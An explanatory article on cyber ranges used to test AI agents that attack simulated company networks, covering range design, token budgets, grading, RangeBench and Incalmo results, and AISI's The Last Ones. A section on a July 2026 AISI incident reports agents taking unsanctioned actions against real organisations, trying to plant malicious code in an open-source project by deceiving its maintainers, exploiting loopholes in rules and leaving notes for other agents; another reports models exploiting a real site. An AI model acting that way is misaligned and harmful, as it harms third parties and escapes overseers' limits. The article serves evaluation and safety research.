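# Cyber ranges for testing AI agents that attack computer networks, and how token budgets change the results

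## What is a cyber range, and why test AI agents in one?

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where people or programs can carry out attacks and observers can check what they achieved. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes a copy of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own traffic, web pages and email. For most of their history, ranges have served people, mainly students and professional network defenders. More recently, evaluators have begun using them to test whether an AI agent, a language model with access to software tools, can take an attack from a first foothold to a final objective without human help. The results depend partly on the agent's token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing that budget.

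### A small company network

A firm with forty staff might have a computer for each person and a handful of servers for its website, email, shared files and payroll. Each of these machines is a host. The firm's engineers divide the network into subnets, which are groups of hosts that can reach one another directly, and place firewalls between the subnets that pass only approved traffic. The web server sits in an outer subnet that anyone on the internet can reach, staff computers in a second, and the payroll server in a third. The machines that administrators use to run everything else have their own subnet, which a receptionist's computer cannot contact.

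One account can give access to machines in several parts of this layout. An account is an identity with a set of permissions, and its credentials are what proves that identity, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Firms that use Windows usually keep their accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory, a central directory that lets one login work on many hosts. The receptionist's account gives access to her own computer and a shared folder, while an administrator's account may give access to every machine in the building.

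Exercises for human defenders use similarly structured networks. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of how language models can plan attack routes for such exercises, used a network from a large 2025 exercise. The network had 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows computers for users and 5 network devices, with separate compartments for outward-facing services, the intranet, ordinary users and administrators.

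Suppose an attacker takes over the receptionist's computer. Security staff call this first usable position initial access. It achieves little by itself, because the payroll data is elsewhere and the attacker does not yet know which other hosts exist, which of them the firewalls allow this one to contact, or whose credentials would open them. A search of the computer may turn up a login that a technician left behind months ago. That login may open a file server, and a document there may mention the payroll database and the account that maintains it. Using one compromised host or account to reach others is called lateral movement, and the sequence of dependent steps from initial access to the final objective is called the attack chain. Evaluators score an attack by counting its steps. They name the few steps that mark a major stage, such as control of the central directory, and call these milestones.

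### Ranges for people, then for AI agents

The name "cyber range" comes from target practice. Davis and Magrath (2013), in *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, explained that armed forces wanted a separate place to practise because an exercise on a working network may break services that people rely on. Nobody fully controls such a network, so the exercise also can't be repeated under the same conditions. The US Air Force was already using a range called SIMTEX for an exercise named Black Demon in 2002. Training was the main use across the roughly thirty ranges and testbeds in the survey, though some supported product testing and research. By 2020, *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* counted 44 ranges and found that education and research had become the most common use, at 31%. Results from testing AI attackers on a range may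 not apply to real networks, a doubt Davis and Magrath had already raised about stand-alone networks, which cost had kept small and over-simple.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It first tested them in chat, then with short hacking puzzles, and later built simulations of multi-step attacks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). In his February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem, a member of the institute's cyber team, described the move to ranges while it was under way. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated hacking with language models, lists an academic project called Incalmo with ten environments of 25 to 50 hosts each. Its designers based the environments on public reports of real attacks and on earlier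 research. In December 2025, the training company Hack The Box announced a range for AI agents and human operators side by side, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

### Agents, tokens and budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it call tools, see their output and continue working. The model, scaffold and tools together make up the agent. Evaluators set an objective and a starting position, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run on the attacking machine. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record of the attempt, which the model reads before choosing its next action. This repeats until the agent reaches the objective, gives up or uses up its budget.

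Each such attempt is called a run. The same agent makes different choices between runs, so evaluators repeat the run, often five or ten times at AISI, and report the completion rate, which is the share of runs that reach the final objective.

The budget is usually a limit on the number of tokens one run may use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, often words or parts of words. Budgets go into the millions because the model rereads its record at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and the evaluators count everything the model reads, then the first turn uses 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000. Together, the fifty turns use 2.55 million tokens.

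In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens when measuring progress over time, but allows up to 100 million for a run on a range. The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's newest range used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

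### Why short tasks were not enough

Most tests of AI hacking skill are narrow cyber tasks, self-contained exercises that each test one skill. The best-known kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the designer hides a string of characters (the flag) on a deliberately insecure server and the solver proves success by submitting it. AISI's narrow tasks cover skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

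These tasks are useful because a computer can grade them by comparing two strings, and evaluators can run hundreds of attempts and time people on the same tasks. AISI timed people on over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It can therefore express a model's skill as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability.

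In a range, the weaknesses on different hosts depend on one another. In 2026, AISI described its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts had arranged into sequential attack chains, each starting from initial network access. The designers of such a range deliberately build in a route to the objective. The route through The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps.

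Ghanem gave many reasons for the change. Players publish solutions to public challenges, so a model may have seen the answers in its training data. AISI had still adapted some public challenges because past contests already provide human solving times. The basic grade is all or nothing, so evaluators must add checkpoints or read the logs to learn how far a failed agent got. He attributed other faults to custom rather than to the format itself. Most challenges run only on Linux servers, whereas company networks also contain Windows machines. A challenge also ends once the solver has the string, so it doesn't test whether the attacker could have extracted a large amount of data or disrupted a physical process.

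The networks in these challenges are also flat. A challenge has at most a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated software environments), which can all reach one another, so a single scan finds them all. There are few false leads and little slow searching. Organisers leave out the searching because it bores human players, but Ghanem thought it was probably among the most informative areas in which to compare people and models. Good defensive monitoring is rare too, although he said an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check.

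Ghanem granted that evaluators could fix any one of these faults within a capture-the-flag challenge. AISI mostly chose to build ranges from scratch, because existing ranges did not suit it either. Ranges for human trainees often demonstrate one weakness and offer little else to try, while an attack on a company is open-ended and many promising leads go nowhere. Some ranges dated from the early 2020s and suited reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error and have different difficulties from language models. Software that generates ranges automatically tends to lose the connections between parts of a network, such as a document on one host that reveals the layout elsewhere. Ghanem suggested that better ranges were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing.

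AISI also simplified its ranges by assuming that the attacker already had initial access, because there are many ways to get it and the institute wanted to know what an agent could do next. As of April 2026, AISI still listed active defenders and defensive tools among the features its ranges lacked, and it did not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alert. The ranges therefore addressed Ghanem's complaint about flat networks well before they addressed his complaint about detection.

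By then, narrow tasks had also become almost too easy to test the best models. In May 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded nearly 100% of the time on its longest narrow tasks, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task had to be before they began to fail.

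### What a chain adds

To carry out the payroll attack, an agent needs more than the individual techniques. It must remember what it has learned, because a password it finds in the first hour may matter in the ninth, after thousands of lines of output. Several servers may answer its first queries when only one is useful, and time spent on the wrong one is lost. The agent must also work out why a step failed. A login can fail because the password is out of date or because the agent matched it to the wrong account, and each problem needs a different fix. Finally, the agent finds credentials in one place and uses them in another, so it must know which host each account opens and with what permissions. Peng and colleagues treat this tracking of credentials and privileges across systems as the core difficulty of tests with several hosts, and they conclude that tests on a single host cannot support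 claims about lateral movement.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes three levels of testing. A task is a single action, such as writing a piece of code, and measures baseline skill without requiring the agent to sequence steps or adapt. A path is one branch of an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to an objective and the conditions each step depends on. Paths also test planning, decisions and work over a long record, but they cover only part of an operation. A campaign is the full attack, with several possible paths, obstacles and uncertain information, and it lets evaluators see whether an agent adapts and recovers. Campaigns are hard to design and lose their value if they leak into training data, so Irregular keeps its scenarios private. By these definitions, a range with one planted route is closer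 to a path than to a campaign, however many hosts it has.

Irregular's central claim is that models which do well on single tasks commonly fail when they must put those tasks in order, follow a branch or repair an error of their own making. The draft gives no scores to support this, but there is evidence from elsewhere:

- In a contest that Hack The Box ran in April 2025, teams of AI agents solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, on a par with the 403 human teams. On the final multi-step challenges the humans far outperformed them. This is the vendor's own account, and the agents were early ones.
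- Peng and colleagues found that only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain on web challenges that called for a combination of several weaknesses. The rest stalled because the agent had missed a weakness or could not join up the ones it had. These were not even attacks on a network, so some of the difficulty of chaining appears before a second host does.
- *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can install and keep a foothold, included tasks with several target hosts. Two of its models got as far as an installation on at least one host equally often, and yet their results across multiple hosts differed considerably.

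The last comparison is perhaps the most useful of the three, because a test that stopped at the first host would have ranked the two models equally.

A long chain of steps can magnify a small weakness. If an agent succeeds at each of *n* steps with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the chain with probability *pⁿ*. With 32 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes the chain 72% of the time, compared with 52% for an agent that is 98% reliable and 19% for one that is 95% reliable. A narrow test with a hundred questions could easily fail to separate the first two agents, even though their completion rates on the chain differ by twenty percentage points.

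The formula is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. An agent that misunderstands how the firm's accounts work will have trouble at every step that involves them, while one that understands them will pass all of those steps. Successes therefore cluster in some runs and failures in others, which raises the completion rate for the same average reliability. If the agent were 99.5% reliable per step in half of its runs and 90.5% reliable in the other half, the average would still be 95%, but about 45% of runs would finish instead of 19%. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a single hard step that the agent can't bypass can determine whether it finishes.

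Agents can also retry failed steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, with one try per step, would finish a 32-step chain in fewer than one run in a thousand. With three independent tries per step, its reliability per step rises to 99.2% and its completion rate to 77%. Retrying helps only if the agent notices that it has failed, changes its approach and has done no lasting damage, such as locking the account it needed. Each retry uses tokens, which is one reason a larger budget can raise the score.

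## How is a range built, run and contained?

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has about 20 hosts in 4 subnets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack route built into the network. The agent starts with access to the network, finds its hosts and services, and finishes when it controls the whole network. AISI marks named milestones as lines across its charts, so readers can see which stage an average run reached as well as how many steps it completed.

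Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. It has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment.

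Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, but only a newer version of the model later finished Cooling Tower. For that model, at least, Cooling Tower was harder despite having fewer steps. Designers decide what to score as a step, so step counts track progress within one range but are little help in comparing difficulty between ranges.

### Design choices in an expert-built range

The designers start with the topology, which is the arrangement of hosts, subnets and firewalls. In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem explained that AISI chose to run virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers with their own operating systems, on dedicated physical servers. Designers could then put Windows beside Linux, decide which machines could contact which, and install unpatched software fairly safely. AISI's testing software, Inspect, already supported containers, and extra tools could have imitated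 firewalls between them, but it would have been hard to run anything other than Linux or to monitor the network realistically. Ghanem was describing work in progress, and AISI's later posts do not explain how closely the finished range, The Last Ones, follows his plan. They give its number of hosts and subnets but do not list its operating systems.

Designers also need proof that the planted route works, because an agent's failure on an impossible range is uninformative. A government contract notice for AISI's enterprise ranges, reproduced on a tender site as Stotles' *WP 1*, required suppliers to deliver a solver for each task, meaning a worked solution that shows the task is possible, along with an automated grader and human baselines. The notice does not identify the resulting range. AISI has separately thanked the security company SpecterOps for designing and building its ranges, and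 SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises scenarios with "known completion paths".

A working solution proves that one route exists, but there may be others, because twenty hosts running real software may contain weaknesses that the designers never noticed. An agent that found such a weakness might skip six scored steps and still take over the network. The designers would then have to decide whether to credit the skipped steps, and AISI's posts on The Last Ones do not give a rule for this.

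The agent's starting access determines which part of an attack the score covers. On The Last Ones, the agent already has access to the network, so the 32 steps and the 20 hours exclude the work of breaking in. When an audience member asked about attacks that trick users into giving up their credentials, Ghanem replied that AISI did not at the time evaluate whether an agent could exploit users once it was inside the network. The ranges he described therefore tested attacks on machines and accounts, but not on the employees who would use them in a real company.

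The instructions determine how much of the search the agent must do for itself. An evaluator may supply only an address and an objective, add a map of the network, or name the weakness on each target. An expert can also help during a run. In what AISI calls task-based probing, the expert watches the agent and suggests things to try between its actions. Ghanem values these sessions for qualitative information about how close an agent is to a solution, but a solve with an expert's help can't count towards the same completion rate as an unaided one. AISI's posts on The Last Ones don't include the agent's instructions, so readers can't judge how much guidance it had.

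The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts, so agents can contact every host repeatedly and use up only tokens. This favours an agent that searches widely over one that chooses its targets carefully. AISI expected such ranges to become too easy to show differences between the strongest models. In April 2026 it was planning new ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response and endpoint detection (software on each host that looks for signs of an attack).

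The human time estimate is probably the least reliable of the published figures. AISI gives the same 20 hours in two posts, and neither reports a timed attempt by a person. A private range lacks the many entrants who supply solving times in a public hacking contest, and a single attempt would take an expert days. An estimate based on the planted route may also allow too little time for false leads, since the route contains none. The figure is good enough to place The Last Ones at around half a working week, but too rough to support a precise comparison, such as a claim that an agent was 30% faster than a person.

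### Checking a step without trusting the agent

An agent's account of its own run is weak evidence, because the agent can misread a tool's output and report that it controls the payroll server when it has only logged in to an old copy. Evaluators therefore need to confirm each step without relying on what the agent writes.

The easiest way to check whether an agent reached its target is to hide a string there, as in a capture-the-flag challenge. If the designer puts the string in the payroll database, an agent that submits it has proved that it read the string, but not where it found it. If a backup on the file server contains the same string, the agent can get credit without reaching the database.

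Checking the machine's state tests more directly whether a step had its intended result. A program outside the agent's reach inspects the target for the change the step should have caused. Ghanem wanted ranges to measure effects this way. An industrial range could imitate the controller of a physical process and check whether the agent had affected it.

Evaluators can also read the log of the run, or have a program read it. Ghanem found automatic graders useful for summarising where agents got stuck across hundreds or thousands of runs. But a log mixes tool output with the agent's own statements, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for confirming a success. AISI reports the average number of steps each model completes on The Last Ones, but does not explain in its posts how it confirms that a step was completed.

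*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. Every vulnerable host has a private objective, which is a hidden marker if the host's weakness would let an attacker read one, and otherwise a specific change on the host. A separate verifier checks who acted, on which target, what changed and whether the objectives were met in the right order. The agent sees neither the value of the objective nor the test for it, and claims in its transcript do not count as evidence. The check on order rules out the backup problem, because an agent that reached the last objective first would get no credit for a completed chain.

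### Building ranges automatically

Experts can build only a few ranges by hand. RangeFactory, from researchers at Peking University, Southeast University and Huawei, assembles them from vulnerabilities that other people have already packaged and that are listed in the public CVE catalogue. The hard part is connecting them, because two vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit separately may not work in sequence. One that only lets the attacker read files doesn't help if the next attack requires running commands. Even when the first gives the attacker the access that the second requires, a firewall rule may block a connection that the second attack needs.

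The software begins by testing each vulnerability alone. One AI agent attacks it with the help of public reproduction material, and a verifier confirms the result. Another agent then tests what the attacker can now do, such as run commands, reach another network or obtain a credential. The software records only the abilities that a test has confirmed. The result is a reusable building block that lists what the attack needs, what it lets the attacker do, and a procedure that worked. Of 257 vulnerabilities, 239 became building blocks. The other 18 had missing files or did not behave reliably.

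Next, the software joins blocks that fit. It uses templates of a company network with three layers, such as an outward-facing zone, internal applications and a data store. Each layer has one empty slot. Put simply, a block fits the next slot if the attacker already holds everything the block needs from earlier compromises. The software then adds what the block gives to what the attacker holds, and moves to the next slot. It also checks practical conditions that it can determine in advance, such as whether the firewalls allow the traffic. It rejected 92.3% of the 23,789 proposed combinations before starting any machines, which left 1,840 candidates.

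In the last stage, the software deploys each candidate and has an agent attack the whole chain, using the recorded procedure for each block. If the attack fails, a diagnosing agent decides whether the attacker made a mistake or the blocks are incompatible. The attacker tries again after a mistake, and the software records incompatible combinations so that it can avoid them later. This left 1,148 validated ranges, or 62.4% of the candidates. They contain 287 distinct chains, each in four network sizes, so 287 is the better measure of their variety.

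Builders need to run the full attack because a network can start up correctly and still have no working route. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 passed the checks on their machines and services, but the agent completed the attack on only 120. With those checks alone, a builder would have accepted 70 ranges without a proven solution. When Jiang and colleagues joined blocks at random instead of matching them, 4% of the candidates worked from end to end, compared with 60% under the full procedure.

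This method of validation also limits how hard the ranges can be. The validating agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so every accepted chain is one that this model could finish when given the procedures. Another model, Kimi-K3, retried 150 of the rejected candidates and completed 12, so some of the rejected ranges were sound, and probably some of the harder ones were too. A benchmark selected this way suits the models of its time, but a much stronger agent may soon finish nearly every run.

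### What RangeBench found

Jiang and colleagues turned the validated ranges into a benchmark called RangeBench. They tested the Chinese models Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Each model ran once per range and condition, for up to 300 turns or one hour. None of them saw the procedures from the construction stage, but in the main condition they received the entry address, the objective, a network map, the identity of the vulnerability on each target and any credentials they would need.

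| Model | Breached the entry host | Completed the chain | Stopped after breaching the entry host | Completed with address and objective only | Completed with a map added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

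The first three columns of results come from the main condition. The third is a share of only the runs that breached the entry host, and the others are shares of all runs.

Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that breached the first host did not go on to breach all three, which Jiang and colleagues call a "sustained-compromise gap". Kimi-K3 breached the first host in 73.8% of runs, the second in 87% of the runs that had breached the first, and the third in 87% of those that had breached the second. The other models also did better per host after the entry, on average. Much of the gap therefore comes from requiring three successes instead of one, and it doesn't show that later hosts were harder. Selection probably also raises the later rates, because the runs that get past the entry tend to be on ranges the model can cope with. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need runs that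 start from a standard foothold to separate the effect of harder vulnerabilities from trouble with sustaining a long attack.

Giving the agents more information had a far larger effect, though a map of the network alone raised the completion rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. When Kimi-K3 also received the identities of the vulnerabilities and the credentials, its completion rate rose from 20.1% to 55.7%. The weakest model with full information beat the strongest one with only a map. Some of this gain may reflect what the models had learned in training about the named vulnerabilities, all of which are public. The credentials also removed part of the work that makes lateral movement difficult. A completion rate from a range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the agent received.

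To test the effect of size, Jiang and colleagues kept each chain the same and added hosts that played no part in it, raising the number of visible hosts from about 7 to as many as about 50. Completion rates fell by around 10 percentage points for every model, while tool calls rose by 51–74%. The time limit may explain part of the fall. On the largest networks, the median run took 56.7 minutes for Kimi-K3 and about an hour or slightly more for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so many runs must have ended at or near the limit. But the limit can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6-Luna's completion rate fell almost as much and its median run on those networks took only 35 minutes.

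The statistical margins are wide. Jiang and colleagues count 287 independent chains rather than 1,148 ranges, because the four sizes of each chain are related. Their deliberately cautious 95% margin for a completion rate is √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 287)), or about ±8 percentage points, and it doubles to ±16 for a difference between two conditions. The effect of network size falls within the 16-point margin, as do the gaps between models adjacent in the ranking. The gain from naming the vulnerabilities and supplying the credentials exceeds that margin for all four models.

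### Expert-built and generated ranges

Expert-built ranges can be closer to a company's network. RangeBench consists of Linux containers and straight chains of three compromises, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim to cover Windows domains, cloud accounts or branching attacks. Those omissions matter because a central account directory connects much of an ordinary office network. Ghanem's objection that generators lose the links between distant parts of a network also still partly applies, because RangeFactory preserves the technical dependencies between one compromise and the next, but its extra hosts are only background.

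Generated ranges offer more variety. Someone who tests on a single range can't easily tell general skill from familiarity with the few techniques that range requires. AISI treats its comparison of open and closed models on ranges as weaker evidence than its comparison on narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges than tasks. With 287 chains, one unusual host has little influence on the average. Generation also makes it easier to run controlled comparisons, such as the same attack in networks of four sizes.

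The costs are hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues report about 26 minutes of machine time per accepted range, including time spent on rejected candidates. That figure excludes the initial testing of the vulnerabilities and the human work of setting up the system, whose hours they did not record. AISI does not give the cost of building The Last Ones in its posts, but it reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices ten runs cost less than $1,000, so the experts' labour is probably the larger expense until a range has been used heavily.

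Both expert-built and generated ranges can be compromised by leaking into training data. AISI's contract notice required suppliers not to test the tasks on any model with logging, presumably because a company that keeps the logs might later train on them. If an expert-built range leaks, its owner loses something that took a long time to make. A generator can produce new combinations of vulnerabilities, but the vulnerabilities are public, and a model may recognise each one even if it has never seen them together. Jiang and colleagues also kept 5,541 transcripts of attacks on their ranges, partly so that developers could train future attack agents. A model trained on those transcripts would have seen RangeBench's chains, so its score would no longer be a reliable measure of its ability. The researchers plan to restrict access to the transcripts.

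### The incident of July 2026

A range also needs a boundary that keeps the attack inside it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the agents were working on cyber ranges at the time. AISI was comparing two unnamed ranges, one existing and one new, and had completed 122 runs on them with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

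In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of any resulting harm.

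AISI traced the behaviour to a combination of causes, including the difficulty of the task and the agents' persistence. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but agents also left the range in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, an omission that the law firm Pinsent Masons also notes in its account of the institute's technical report. The report lists five possible factors.

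AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, thought the combination of internet access and disabled filters made it entirely unsurprising. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt in the appendix of AISI's technical report and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI's own list of causes largely supports Schneier's reading. It is still unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real, and AISI describes its evidence as mixed.

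The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox, which isolates them from the institute's other systems. A range also needs a boundary between itself and the public internet, and AISI had left that one open on purpose. This boundary can also fail by accident. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* describes an evaluation at Irregular on 29 July in which a configuration error gave OpenAI's models access to the internet. The models exploited a real site, mistaking it for part of the test.

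### Containment and the validity of a solve

AISI is now adding fine-grained network controls to its ranges, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. The late discovery shows why live monitoring matters. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It detected the traffic through general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

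Tighter controls make a range less realistic, since a human attacker can look things up and download tools. Designers can recover some of that realism by keeping copies of common tools inside the range, or by simulating the wider internet, as ranges for human trainees have long done. A list of approved websites is not fully reliable. The agents in AISI's incident acted through GitHub, where programmers both download software and publish their own, so the controls would have to allow downloads but block publishing. RangeFactory is stricter and runs its attacks on isolated networks.

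An open boundary can also make the scores unreliable. A completion rate counts each run as an independent attempt, but one of AISI's agents left public messages for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. If one agent in ten works out a route and four others follow its notes, the completion rate is 50%, although only one agent found the route on its own. Public notes about a private range could also end up in the training data of future models, which AISI's rule about logging was presumably meant to prevent.

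How an agent reaches the objective also matters. If it obtained the hidden data by deceiving an outsider, a grader that only compared strings would record a success, even though the agent had not completed the attack chain. RangeFactory's verifier would catch many such cases because it checks the actor, the target and the order of events. This problem may not have affected AISI's results. A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment under Schneier's post wrote that Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run with unsanctioned behaviour.

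Failures can also mislead, because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill if its instructions wrongly imply that the range has no legitimate solution. Evaluators should exclude or repeat such runs. A solver doesn't prevent this problem, since it proves only that the network is solvable, not that the agent received the right description of it. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It describes open internet access as standard in its cyber testing up to then, so the same doubts apply to its earlier range results. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

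## How far have agents got on ranges with a planted route?

In 2025, agents attacking simulated company networks rarely captured even one valuable target unless specialised attack software carried out much of the attack. By May 2026, one model finished The Last Ones in more than half of its runs. The size of the improvement is hard to measure because the 2025 and 2026 evaluations used different networks, scaffolds, budgets and definitions of success.

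### MHBench and the effect of a scaffold

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first systematic tests of language models on attacks across many hosts. It first appeared in January 2025 and was later extended to newer models. Its benchmark, MHBench, now has 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 hosts, all without defenders. The agent starts outside the network with a range of external addresses and a goal, either to steal key files or to take full control of key hosts. One network imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers got in through two web servers, found a login stored in plain text on one of them, and used it to reach 48 databases.

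The researchers first ran existing systems on 10 of the networks, usually five times each. The scaffolds included a popular open-source system and ExpertPromptShell, whose prompt the researchers had written with an expert at an AI company. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system succeeded on a network if it took just one key asset in any run, but most systems took nothing. The best combination, ExpertPromptShell with Sonnet 4, copied data from one database in the Equifax network and some of the data in one other network. Caldera, an older attack tool with over 1,000 actions and no language model, did no better than the rest.

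Singer and colleagues then compared the logs with reference solutions. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of what ExpertPromptShell did was irrelevant to the attack. It also made mistakes in relevant tasks. When it failed to break into a host, it never found the weaknesses on the hosts behind it. When it did capture a host, its control was often too fragile to support the next move. Its record of the run also filled up with unhelpful detail. On one network, the record reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command added over 30,000 characters of file paths.

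Incalmo, the researchers' own system, takes most of this work away from the model. The model only plans, choosing from five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges, search a host for information, and copy data out. Conventional programs carry out each task with a library of known attacks. Other software keeps a database of everything found so far, works out which routes are open, and maintains control of captured hosts. The model can query the database instead of rereading the output of every command.

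A run on the Equifax network shows how the planner and the programs divide the work. Sonnet 4, the planner, had the programs run a scan, which found vulnerable web servers, and then chose one to attack. That server did not help, so the model tried another and had the programs search it, which turned up stored credentials. It used them to move to the database servers and instructed the programs to copy the data out. The programs found a way to send the data out through a web server.

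With Sonnet 4 as the planner and 75 minutes per run, Incalmo took at least one key asset on 37 of the 40 networks. ExpertPromptShell did so on 3 with the same model. Incalmo succeeded in all five runs on 28 networks, but it collected every key asset on only 9, even with the assets from all five runs pooled. Sometimes the model stopped after taking one asset. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model did not seem to account for hosts that only a scan from inside the network can reveal.

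Singer and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time and rerunning ten models on the 10 original networks. Without the five high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any network, although the models could still choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file. Without direct access to the database and the route-finding software, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The choice of model mattered less. With the full system, every model, including some small, cheap ones, succeeded on 6 to 9 of the 10 networks.

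These results suggest that the models of 2025 could often choose a sensible next task but could not reliably carry it out. In a smaller test on three networks, the researchers replaced all the conventional programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three. The 37 out of 40 result therefore measures a model combined with a good deal of expert-written attack software. It may also be somewhat inflated, because the same team built both the networks and the attack library.

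Someone estimating what a skilled criminal group could do should take the Incalmo figure seriously, since criminals could write similar software. Incalmo also costs no more than $15 per successful attack, partly because the model reads so little. Even the most expensive experiment used under 6 million tokens. But someone comparing models learns little from a test in which the scaffold handles so much of the attack that strong and weak models get similar scores.

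Later in 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reported a 50% success rate on its cyber ranges for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called alias1, and 30% for the baseline model alias0. Its ranges and scoring differ from MHBench's, so the 50% doesn't show an improvement over ExpertPromptShell's 3 out of 40.

### The Last Ones in April and May 2026

AISI's April 2026 test started later in the attack, because agents on The Last Ones begin with access to the network. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack. It did so in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over 10 runs.

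The averages probably overstate the difference between typical runs of these two models. If a finished run counts as 32 steps, the three finished runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the models therefore comes from the three finished runs. AISI's chart shows the best and worst result at each level of spending but not the individual runs, so it is unclear whether the other seven all stopped at the same obstacle.

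Comparisons with older models are less reliable because AISI ran those models less often at the full budget. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had 10 runs each, none beyond 10 million tokens. AISI marks the 10-million point on its chart because several averages beyond it come from fewer runs.

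In May 2026, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI had already reported on GPT-5.5, and it did not explain in the May post whether the three successes came from the same set of runs as its earlier report.

AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. The results on The Last Ones are weak support for this on their own, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the completion rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The better evidence is that the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had not.

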